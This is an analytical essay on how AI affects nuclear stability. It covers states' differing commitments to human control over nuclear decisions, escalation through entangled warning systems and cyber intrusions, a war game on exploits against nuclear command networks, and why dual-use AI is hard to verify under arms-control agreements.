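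Outsiders therefore rely on technical journals, company announcements and news reports. These sources are better at showing what AI could do for a weapon than what it already does. For example, Saalman's survey includes China's DF-26 missile because pattern recognition would help it hit moving ships, but that doesn't show that the missile uses AI.

Chinese researchers draw heavily on American publications, so Beijing can take an American article speculating about how AI might find mobile missiles as evidence of what Washington intends. The Tsinghua scholars argued that AI could cause instability by making a state's retaliation less credible, even without destroying its ability to retaliate. Trinkunas and Lin similarly warn that hype about new technologies affects decisions long before a crisis.

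### Three phrases for human involvement

Most nuclear-armed states that have taken a position say that people should stay in charge, but they word this differently and so commit themselves to different things.

In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a minimum, this means that a person makes that decision. It does not cover the software that detects an attack or suggests a response. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. "Informing" could include early warning and intelligence, but the United States has not specified which actions are critical. The Trump administration published no new review in 2025, though the head of US Strategic Command repeated the promise to the Senate that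 March.

The American standard for conventional weapons, set out in a Pentagon directive, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, who helped to draft the directive as a Pentagon official, says it deliberately avoids the word "loop", which would imply that someone supervises a weapon until impact. A guided missile already steers itself after launch. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the target and the weapon, even if he or she cannot intervene later.

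"Meaningful human control" is a standard for the quality of a person's involvement. It comes from the debate about autonomous conventional weapons and has no agreed definition. A 2024 UN report lists some of what states think it requires, including enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to interrupt the weapon. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to ban spending on nuclear launches by any autonomous system that is not under such control.

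Suppose an AI system reports an incoming attack with 97 per cent confidence and recommends one response. The president has six minutes to decide and no way to check the data, and approves the response. This is human control in the narrowest sense, because a person made the decision. It counts as human judgement only if the president seriously considered refusing. It is hardly meaningful control, because the president could not tell whether the system was wrong. Governments could all sincerely endorse human control and still disagree about whether to allow this system.

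Saalman's study does not cover Russia, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* does, along with Pakistan, Britain and France. The table combines the two accounts.

| State | Nuclear decisions | Autonomous and other conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human "in the loop" for critical actions | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
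| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control of "relevant weapon systems" |
| Russia | No clear official position on AI | Opposes defining "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement |
| India | No clear official position on AI | Human judgement and oversight are "essential", with broad exemptions |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 text on human control and involvement | Wants restrictions, supervision and national oversight |
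| United Kingdom | Endorsed the same text | Human involvement depends on the weapon and context |
| France | Endorsed the same text | Human chain of command and human responsibility |

China's wording has changed. A Chinese white paper from November 2025 called for human control of "relevant weapon systems", a phrase China had used in 2021, but did not mention nuclear weapons. The official English version also introduced the term "human primacy". Saalman takes this wording as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may be shifting. However, it is weak evidence of a retreat, because the passage dealt with military AI in general and "relevant weapon systems" could include nuclear weapons.

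The clearest Russian statement comes from the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who said that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because Russia had not fully studied the technology. That objection could disappear as the technology improves, but he also said that such powerful weapons need constant human attention. According to Western studies cited by SIPRI, Russian experts broadly agree that people should remain central to nuclear decisions.

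India would exempt all uncrewed vehicles from any rules on autonomous weapons. It would also exempt weapons already in use that have a person "in the loop", who must approve each attack, or "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. These exemptions would cover much of what might worry Pakistan. Some Indian experts want stricter limits. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, proposes physically separating launch systems from early-warning and decision-support software, and perhaps forbidding AI from generating options for leaders.

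Pakistan supports human control but has very little time to exercise it. In the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an airbase near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time a person could do little more than accept or reject a program's answer. SIPRI sees this time pressure as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI.

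### How an attack on a satellite can look like a first strike

Vague wording matters less if each side can see what the other is doing. In a war, entanglement makes this difficult. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes how conventional attacks on shared warning and communication systems could lead to nuclear war. His argument doesn't depend on AI, but the following version adds an AI targeting program to it:

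1. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese commanders want their conventional missiles to get past American missile defences. A targeting program recommends disabling an American satellite that detects missile launches, and they do so.
2. The satellite also watches for nuclear attacks. American officers know that they have lost part of their nuclear warning system, but not why China attacked it.
3. They may conclude that China is about to launch nuclear weapons and wants to weaken the defences of the American mainland. Acton calls this misinterpreted warning.
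4. Even if they reject that explanation, they may fear losing the sensors that they would need to hunt Chinese nuclear missiles later. They then have a reason to act while they still can. Acton calls this problem the damage-limitation window.
5. The United States issues a nuclear threat, or attacks anti-satellite weapons deeper inside China than it has struck before.
6. Chinese leaders, who already fear a disarming attack, think that it has begun. They move their mobile missiles out of their bases, and American officers take this as preparation to fire.

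The program in the first step may have worked as designed. If its designers set it to rank targets by their value in the conventional battle, the satellite would come near the top, and the ranking would ignore its nuclear role. An officer might notice the problem, but would have less time to do so if the program produced targets quickly.

Acton later added a preface because readers thought he was claiming that the United States could disarm China or Russia. He thinks it cannot. But the United States plans for damage limitation, and its leaders may not understand how likely it is to fail, so they could escalate to protect an ability they don't really have.

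*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes the same danger when American forces attack first. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them to protect its satellites, and Russia might then think a nuclear strike was coming. China could not easily tell whether an American underwater drone was hunting its attack submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles. Drones may also take more risks than crewed submarines.

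Governments disagree about how likely inadvertent escalation is. Experts and officials in China and Russia generally do not consider it a serious risk, according to Acton and colleagues, who argue that this belief makes escalation more likely because leaders who rule out misunderstandings will interpret an ambiguous attack as deliberate. China may even see a benefit in entanglement, since an enemy that cannot tell China's nuclear missiles from its conventional ones may hesitate to attack either.

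No war between nuclear powers has tested these ideas. The closest case is Ukraine's drone campaign, which damaged Russian bombers and early-warning radars without provoking a nuclear response. This gives the sceptics some support. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. The same damage from American missiles would alarm Russia far more.

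New weapons can entangle systems that used to be separate. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) gives the example of long-range conventional gliders, which would be hard for ground radars to detect. If the United States deployed them, Russia would probably use its early-warning satellites to detect them. The United States would then have a reason to attack those satellites, even if they had no role in conventional war before.

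### Cyberattacks that nobody can see

A government usually knows when a missile has hit its radar, but it may not know that someone is inside its network. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) identifies three ways a state could wrongly conclude that a rival was attacking its nuclear forces. It might mistake spying for preparation to destroy a system. Malware meant for a conventional network might spread to a nuclear one. Or the state might blame its main opponent for a third party's break-in.

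Fear of a rival's skill could cause a false alarm even without an intrusion. Let a be the chance that an attack is under way, and d the chance that the state would notice one. If it notices nothing, the remaining chance of an attack is

a(1 − d) / (1 − ad).

Suppose that in a severe crisis leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has attacked their systems. If they expect to notice nine attacks in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If they believe the rival's AI would let them notice only one in ten, finding nothing lowers it only to about 18 per cent. A technician may then struggle to convince anyone that an ordinary fault is not an attack.

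Acton warns that such fears could also make states less careful in peacetime. A state might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons because it worries that a hacker could use the locks to block an authorized launch.

Experts within one country can disagree sharply about the cyber threat to nuclear forces. Three Russian specialists, one of them a former general in the missile forces, argued that Russia's nuclear command networks were probably not vulnerable to cyberattack because they were isolated. At about the same time, another prominent Russian scholar said cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces. A rival trying to predict how Moscow would react to an intrusion would have to guess which view Russia's leaders held.

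### When companies own the satellites

Armed forces also increasingly share systems with civilian customers. Hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers attacked a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. They knocked out tens of thousands of modems and disrupted internet services elsewhere in Europe, according to CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space*. An attack meant for the Ukrainian military thus affected countries outside the war, some of them members of a nuclear alliance.

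The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the United States is moving to a mix of commercial, foreign and government space systems. An attacker may not know which company carries messages for nuclear forces, and the company may not know either. SatNews (2026) reports that US Space Command planned quarterly exercises with commercial firms, starting in March 2026, on the use of a nuclear weapon in space.

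Commercial satellites could also make escalation less likely. If thousands of them can carry the same message, losing a few need not cause alarm. They help most if the armed forces can switch between suppliers in practice, and least if several suppliers depend on the same software or ground station.

### A war game about a secret advantage

Real cases of weakness in nuclear command are rare and secret, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a war game to study how leaders would react to one. Over 12 sessions, 580 players took part, divided at random into 115 teams of four to six. About 71 per cent of players were American, most were senior professionals from government, the military, business or universities, and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

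Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took control of that region. In the second, it invaded the rest of the country, and the players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis. Nobody played the neighbour, and the teams never saw how it responded.

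The teams differed only in what they knew about cyberattacks. Some had an "exploit", a way into the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Others learned of a vulnerability that gave the neighbour the same kind of access to their own NC3. Some had both, and a control group had neither. Schneider and colleagues described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words.

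| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used exploit, first crisis | Used exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None provided | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | None provided | 0% |

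No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9 per cent of teams did, all of which had the exploit. One player who pushed for nuclear use reported that their team had removed them as head of government.

The vulnerable teams mostly became more cautious, although many theories predict that a vulnerable state will fire early, before it loses the ability to fire. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent said in the first crisis that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so in the second. Some players doubted that their weapons would work.

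However, their caution also created dangers, because many vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking officers authority to launch or turned to automated retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful attack on the command network, and planned to inform the neighbour.

The cyber exploit made teams bolder. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the exploit alone, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. Players often regarded the exploit as less likely to cause escalation because it was covert, although it disabled the other side's nuclear deterrent.

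Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The better evidence comes from teams without the exploit. In the second crisis, a little over 30 per cent of them wrote one into their plans with no information about whether it existed. Overconfidence is less obvious among the teams with the exploit, since their instructions said it would probably work.

The nuclear-use figures come from only about ten teams. If the exploit made no difference and the groups were equal in size, the chance that all ten teams had it would be about one in a thousand, so the link with the exploit is probably real. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is much less certain, because it amounts to roughly three teams.

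### What the game implies for AI

The game applies most directly to AI that finds software flaws, because a state with such a tool might believe it had the kind of exploit the players had. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made that exploit unrealistically powerful. A real network with several independent routes would be harder to shut down. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of cutting each of five independent routes, the chance of cutting all five is about 3 per cent.

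Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) argues that a command network with a few central hubs is efficient but can give states a reason to escalate deliberately, and that a complex network shared with conventional forces makes inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. A state that adds AI to its intelligence networks might therefore gain speed but also create a hub worth attacking.

The game provides less evidence about AI that tracks missiles. Leaders may become overconfident in that AI too, but they would have to follow the tracking with visible attacks, so they could not treat it as a quiet, reversible step. The game also provides little evidence about AI advisers, because no team had one. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental games to study how people make such decisions with AI.

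The two countries in the game were also equally strong. When Schneider and colleagues asked players how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed their plans, at least 40 per cent said they would have used more cyber operations in either case. This suggests that inequality would not make leaders more careful with these tools, but a survey answer is weaker evidence than a decision in the game.

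### The argument for using AI

Some analysts put more weight on what AI could contribute. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) agrees that people must make launch decisions but argues that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

One hypothetical example is an American conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model might estimate a 68 per cent chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks, a 20 per cent chance that it would do nothing, and a 12 per cent chance that it would use a nuclear weapon against Guam or Hawaii. Commanders would consider these estimates alongside other advice.

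Such a forecast could be useful if it made a commander think about a reaction that the staff had overlooked. The percentages are harder to defend, because telling a true 12 per cent risk from a true 6 per cent risk would take roughly a hundred comparable crises, and there have been very few. The war game also suggests that leaders may treat a precise number as more certain than it is.

Sethi gives a different reason not to exaggerate the danger. Even with AI, she argues, an attacker can never rule out retaliation. This resembles China's old reliance on an attacker's uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed. She still worries about AI, partly because leaders may come to believe, without good reason, that they can rule out retaliation.

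### Overestimating and underestimating a lead

Leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. Suppose again that a weaker state has 50 missile launchers. A stronger state with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one would almost certainly miss some, but at 99 per cent it would probably destroy them all. The table shows what can go wrong when either government confuses the two cases.

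| True chance for each launcher | Stronger state believes | Weaker state believes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 90% | The stronger state attacks and suffers retaliation |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | The weaker state prepares to fire early, although nobody plans to attack it |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | Both have reasons to strike first, although an attack would almost certainly fail |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | The weaker state leaves its missiles exposed, and the stronger state may be tempted |

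In the second and third cases, the weaker state behaves as it would if the gap were real. It may delegate launch authority or rely on launch on warning, which creates a real risk of accidental war. Sethi distinguishes similar errors. A state that thinks it is far behind may threaten to use nuclear weapons early, while one that wrongly believes it is superior may be too willing to use its AI.

A state that underestimates a rival sees no immediate cause for alarm, so it doesn't fix its own weaknesses. It may then discover its mistake during a crisis, when delegating launch authority is one of the few things it can still do quickly.

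Sethi quotes the argument in a 2018 RAND report that AI may be destabilizing because "it works just well enough to feed uncertainty". But in the war game, uncertainty mostly made players cautious and confidence made them aggressive. Both can be true if the effect of uncertainty depends on the decision. A leader who doubts that an attack will work has a reason not to launch it, while one who doubts that the country's own weapons will survive has a reason to change how officers control them, and that change may last long after the crisis.

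The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how damaging a false belief can be. Many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged them. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which left Khrushchev at a real disadvantage.

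Satellite photographs could correct an overestimate of a rival's missile launchers because launchers are large and stand in the open, but they cannot correct an overestimate of its software.

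## Why dual-use AI is hard to verify

States that fear a rival's lead in AI could try to negotiate limits, but it would be unusually difficult for each side to verify that the other was complying. A program that searches satellite pictures for missile launchers can run in an ordinary data centre, on the same chips that a bank uses. Photographs of the building do not show which program is running, and foreign inspectors who went inside to find out could learn many of the owner's other secrets.

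In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute these two difficulties to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, a state needs closer monitoring to catch a rival cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much harm the monitoring does.

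### What inspectors can tell apart, and what else they see

Vaynman and Volpe judge how easily a technology's military and civilian versions can be told apart using four criteria: appearance, how states develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. Battleships are easy to distinguish on all four. They have heavy guns and armour, shipyards build them differently from cargo ships, and a converted cargo ship makes a poor substitute. Military and civilian biotechnology are hard to tell apart, partly because some organisms that could serve as weapons also have peaceful uses and are too small to see.

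To see why integration matters, suppose two states ban armed drones and let each other inspect civilian drone factories. The inspectors might notice a weakness in a part that unarmed military drones also use. They could also estimate how many military drones the factory could make in a war, note where to bomb it, and steal commercial designs. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, learns very little about the owner's tanks or aircraft.

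Vaynman and Volpe tested their argument on 24 weapon technologies. They counted five of these as two cases each because the technologies had changed so much, for a total of 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970 and early space technology. States agreed on limits, with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships, tanks and aircraft. States often agreed on limits but relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
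| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States agreed on some limits, either narrow ones or ones with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. |

Nuclear technology shows that states can reach an agreement even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspections. States accepted them because the inspectors would see little beyond the nuclear industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention any risk to the army. They also saw a benefit in showing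 Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

The pattern is clear, but the worst group contains only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves. At least one rating is debatable, because they classify aircraft as easy to distinguish. Coe and Vaynman report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that between the world wars American officials ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended. British officials had similar doubts. An expert today can easily tell a bomber from an airliner, but the negotiators worried about how quickly a factory could switch from one to the other, and the same worry applies to AI.

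### Missiles became easier to identify

Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from two technologies that changed in opposite directions around 1970.

Early space rockets were modified missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on an intercontinental missile in 1957, and the United States used Atlas missiles for its first crewed orbital flights. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences. Under the proposal, both sides would have to declare their rocket factories, announce every launch and let observers examine each rocket before launch, so that neither could stockpile space rockets for use as missiles. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted that they could accept their own plan, because inspections of warhead-carrying vehicles might reveal how American missiles got past defences.

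By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles were easy to tell apart. Space rockets had grown larger, but they still used liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites after days of preparation. Missiles stood in remote underground silos, ready to launch at short notice. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union on their first limits on long-range missiles.

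Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to better spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without the other's help. The later paper, which Jane Vaynman also co-wrote, gives more weight to differences between the rockets. In 1962 American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities but could not separate the civilian programme from the military one. By 1971 it could, and its analysts attributed this to differences between the rockets rather than to sharper images. This is good evidence that distinguishability mattered, but each side still had to count the other's silos, so the agreement probably needed both better satellites and more distinguishable rockets.

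The difference between missiles and space rockets could shrink again. Iran and China have both launched satellites from mobile launchers, and Iran has tested solid-fuel rockets for its space programme that could also help it develop missiles.

### Anti-satellite weapons became harder to identify

In the 1960s a satellite's orbit and radio signals usually revealed its purpose. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that anyone who knew what to look for could identify most Soviet spacecraft from public information. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has no inspections because American officials thought they would notice a serious violation and saw little reason for the Soviet Union to cheat. Ordinary missiles were a cheaper and better way to deliver warheads.

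During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with others. A craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and some Soviet analysts feared that it could drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. American officials thought the Soviet Union might develop weapons under cover of its own docking missions. Satellites had also become essential to conventional forces and to many businesses, so inspections would have revealed much more than before.

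Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a full ban because many spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. It added that inspections might help, but would create an unacceptable risk of exposing American secrets and could disrupt civilian uses of space.

Vaynman and Volpe reject some historians' view that the anti-satellite talks failed because relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. They argue that the talks had stalled well before then, while the same governments signed a second treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979. The comparison is useful because both negotiations took place in the same political climate. The evidence from the 1980s is weaker because the United States was developing its own anti-satellite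 weapon, which it successfully tested in 1985, and a government that wants to keep a weapon can use verification as an excuse.

Civilian and military uses of the same technology are still hard to tell apart. A British-led spacecraft launched in 2018 tested a net and a small harpoon for clearing debris from orbit, and either could also disable a working satellite.

### Why AI looks even worse

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies with the worst prospects for arms control, and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military AI will probably look the same as civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to the system's inner workings. They also argue that AI will be part of so many weapons and products that a state would fear inspections revealing weaknesses in all of them.

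Suppose two states agree not to use AI to track each other's mobile missiles. One of them has a model that counts lorries in satellite pictures, supposedly to study traffic. To find out whether it also recognizes missile launchers, inspectors would want to see its training data and test it on pictures of launchers. But the tests would also show them which decoys fool the model, and the data would show how sharp the owner's satellite pictures are. Even if the model failed every test, the owner could fine-tune it to recognize launchers after the inspectors had left.

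This conclusion about AI is an extrapolation, because AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out components and technologies that only improve other weapons. They provisionally rated some of these, and judged semiconductors and high-performance computers to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Including the excluded technologies would have made the theory look stronger than it is, since states have had little reason to limit them. The prediction about AI therefore rests on its resemblance to drones, cyber weapons and the other cases in that group.

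Integration is also an imperfect measure of the harm that inspections do. A state would probably refuse to let inspectors examine the software in its nuclear command system, because one flaw in that software might let an enemy block every launch order. Yet the software has few uses, so by this measure inspecting it should be fairly safe. AI is also harder to identify at some of Hickey's stages of development than at others, since a missile interceptor that runs AI is plainly a weapon even if the data centre that trained its software is not.

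### How much detection an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman model a deal in which one state promises not to acquire a new weapon and its rival rewards it with a better settlement of their disputes. The first state can break its promise in secret. In each period, trying to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability τ.

The agreement saves the two states a total of S by sparing them the costs of arming and conflict. If the first state succeeds in arming, it gains T compared with being caught and punished. The factor δ, which is less than one, measures how much the states care about the next period. If the rival relies only on its own satellites and spies, an agreement is possible when

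δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλT.

The right side is what the first state can expect to gain by cheating, minus the cost. The left side is the most it can lose. The state loses its reward if it succeeds in arming, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and the rival detects the attempt. The rival can offer a reward of up to S and still be better off than without an agreement.

The following numbers are purely illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Let δ = 0.9, k = 0.05, S = 1 and T = 4. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the condition becomes

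0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.31,

so the rival must detect at least 27 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent and the other values stay the same, the rival must detect 68 per cent. In both cases, a state that kept cheating until it either succeeded or was caught would be caught first about seven times in ten. When arming is quicker, the rival has fewer chances to catch it and must make better use of each one.

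In this example, if the chance of success is above about 26 per cent, even certain detection is not enough. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are short, so that little arming can happen before the rival can react. On that assumption, they prove that an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal only cheating, however tempting cheating is. With perfect inspections, the rival would learn of any arming at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement.

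Battleships take years to build, so rivals have time to respond if a state breaks an arms treaty by building them. Software can leave them less time. A state could copy a permitted model and fine-tune it for a forbidden task in days, while its rival might need months to agree on a response. The rival would have more time if the forbidden task were tracking missiles rather than finding software flaws, because tracking missiles takes much more than a model.

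Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that the rival never mistakes compliance for cheating. They say a modest number of false alarms would not change their main results, but a large number would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even when it complied. False alarms would probably be common with AI. A company that suddenly bought thousands of satellite pictures of roads could be building a delivery service or helping its government find missiles.

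### When inspections reveal too much

If satellites and spies do not detect enough, the rival can ask for inspections. Inspections create what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring strict enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets the rival could use to attack the inspected state.

Let W be what the inspecting state could expect from a conflict if it used everything its inspectors had learned. Let Q be what the inspected state could expect from a conflict without the new weapon, and R what it could expect with it. If the states would otherwise end up in conflict, an agreement also requires

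W + λR + (1 − λ)Q − k/δ ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right side is the total value of what the states are dividing, now and in the future. W is the least the inspecting state will accept, since it could get that much by exploiting its access. The other terms on the left are what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the two sides' demands add up to more than there is to divide, no settlement will satisfy both.

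With δ = 0.9, the total is 10. Suppose that without inspections the inspecting state would expect 8 from a conflict and the other state would expect 1, or 5 if it had the weapon. As in the earlier example, S is 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 and T is 5 − 1 = 4. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success, W can be at most 8.66, so inspections can improve the inspecting state's prospects by at most 0.66. If the chance is 20 per cent, the limit on this improvement is 0.26.

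Suppose that satellites and spies detect 10 per cent of failed attempts, and that inspections can raise this rate. Each increase of 10 percentage points improves the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict by a fixed amount and worsens the other state's by the same amount. The table shows which detection rates would support an agreement.

| Military gain to the inspector per 10 points of detection | Arming succeeds 10% of the time | Arming succeeds 20% of the time |
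|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 28% or more | 71% or more |
| 0.05 | 28% or more | None: 76% needed, 61% is the safe limit |
| 0.20 | Between 32% and 43% | None |
| 0.30 | None: 36% needed, 32% is the safe limit | None |

The detection needed rises slightly down the table because a state with worse prospects in a conflict has more to gain from arming. In the bottom row, any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also make an attack too tempting. There is little leeway when arming is quick. At the top of the right-hand column, a military gain of 0.02 still allows an agreement, but a gain of 0.05 rules it out.

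Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. Iraq had ended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed United Nations inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the programmes, which also protected Hussein. He knew that the United States was trying to overthrow him. The Central Intelligence Agency had placed its people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact coup plotters. American leaders took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was still hiding something.

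Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Recordings of Hussein and his officials discussing the danger to the regime provide good evidence for the claim about inspections. The claim about the war is less certain, because the US government had spent years trying to remove Hussein and might have invaded anyway.

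Negotiators can sometimes redesign inspections to make them less revealing. In the early 1980s the United States proposed banning intermediate-range missiles, with inspections "anytime, anywhere". It later realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The 1987 treaty instead allowed inspections at specified places. At a Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, the Americans planned to use a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left the factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

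Nobody has an equivalent sensor for AI. It would have to show, without revealing anything about the permitted programs, that a data centre was not running a forbidden one. A rule about the amount of computing would be easier to verify this way than a rule about its purpose, since a meter can count calculations without detecting what they are for.

### Why inequality makes inspections harder

Coe and Vaynman say little about unequal rivals, but their model suggests several ways in which a gap in AI would make agreement harder.

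An inspector with better AI can learn more from the same visit. For example, software that searches satellite pictures for missile launchers needs reliable training data. An inspector standing next to a real launcher can record its exact shape, its heat and the vehicles that travel with it. Inspectors can also identify which objects in earlier satellite pictures were decoys. A state with many satellites and good models could use this information to improve every later search, while a state with few satellites and weak models could do little with it. In the table's terms, the AI leader's military gain per inspection is larger.

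Inspections are also riskier for a state with a small arsenal. Suppose that inspections raise an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 80 to 95 per cent. If the inspected state has ten launchers, the chance that it loses all of them rises from 11 to 60 per cent. If it has 200, the chance is still only about one in 28,000. Inspections that the United States and Russia could accept from each other might therefore be too dangerous for Pakistan or North Korea.

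When the weaker side inspects the leader, its experts may not understand the leader's newest models well enough to recognize a forbidden use. They would need more access than the leader's inspectors to reach the same confidence, and the leader would have more secrets to protect. An agreement that gives each side the same number of visits would therefore not give them equal information.

Unequal intelligence can also prevent an agreement that has no inspections. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm. If their costs and gains are the same, an agreement is possible when

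δS ≥ (−k + δλT) / [λ + τ₁(1 − λ)] + (−k + δλT) / [λ + τ₂(1 − λ)],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the chances of detecting each state's failed attempts. Let δ, k and S be as before, with λ = 0.1 and T = 2. If each state detects 30 per cent of the other's attempts, the right side is 0.70. This is less than the 0.90 on the left, so an agreement is possible. If the AI leader detects 55 per cent and its rival only 5 per cent, average detection is the same but the right side rises to about 1.12, and the agreement fails. The leader's better view of its rival cannot make up for the rival's poor view of the leader.

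A weak state may also want to hide its weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low. It considered this acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. British ministers also feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. A nuclear-armed state that was behind in AI might refuse inspections for a similar reason, even if it was complying. As with Iraq, its rivals might then conclude that it was cheating.

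Unequal openness can partly offset unequal capabilities. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor without inspections, and they found that during the Cold War the more open United States usually asked for inspections while the Soviet Union resisted them. American AI companies advertise their models and announce their data centres, and their disputes with the Pentagon appear in public court records. China can learn a lot from this without inspections. But the American government's classified uses of AI, which are the most likely to worry China, are much less visible.

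### Data centres are easy to see

Software gives the most reason for pessimism about verification. But the largest AI models still need enormous data centres, which a state could monitor under a treaty with the methods that Cottier and Bye used to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction between limits on nuclear weapons. A ban on producing nuclear material is easier to monitor because the plants are large, few and slow. A ban on turning that material into a bomb would be much harder to monitor, since a state could do the work quickly on many military bases and disguise it as tests of ordinary explosives. Training a leading AI model resembles producing the material, and fine-tuning it for military use resembles building the bomb, so an agreement would be easier to verify if it limited training rather than fine-tuning.

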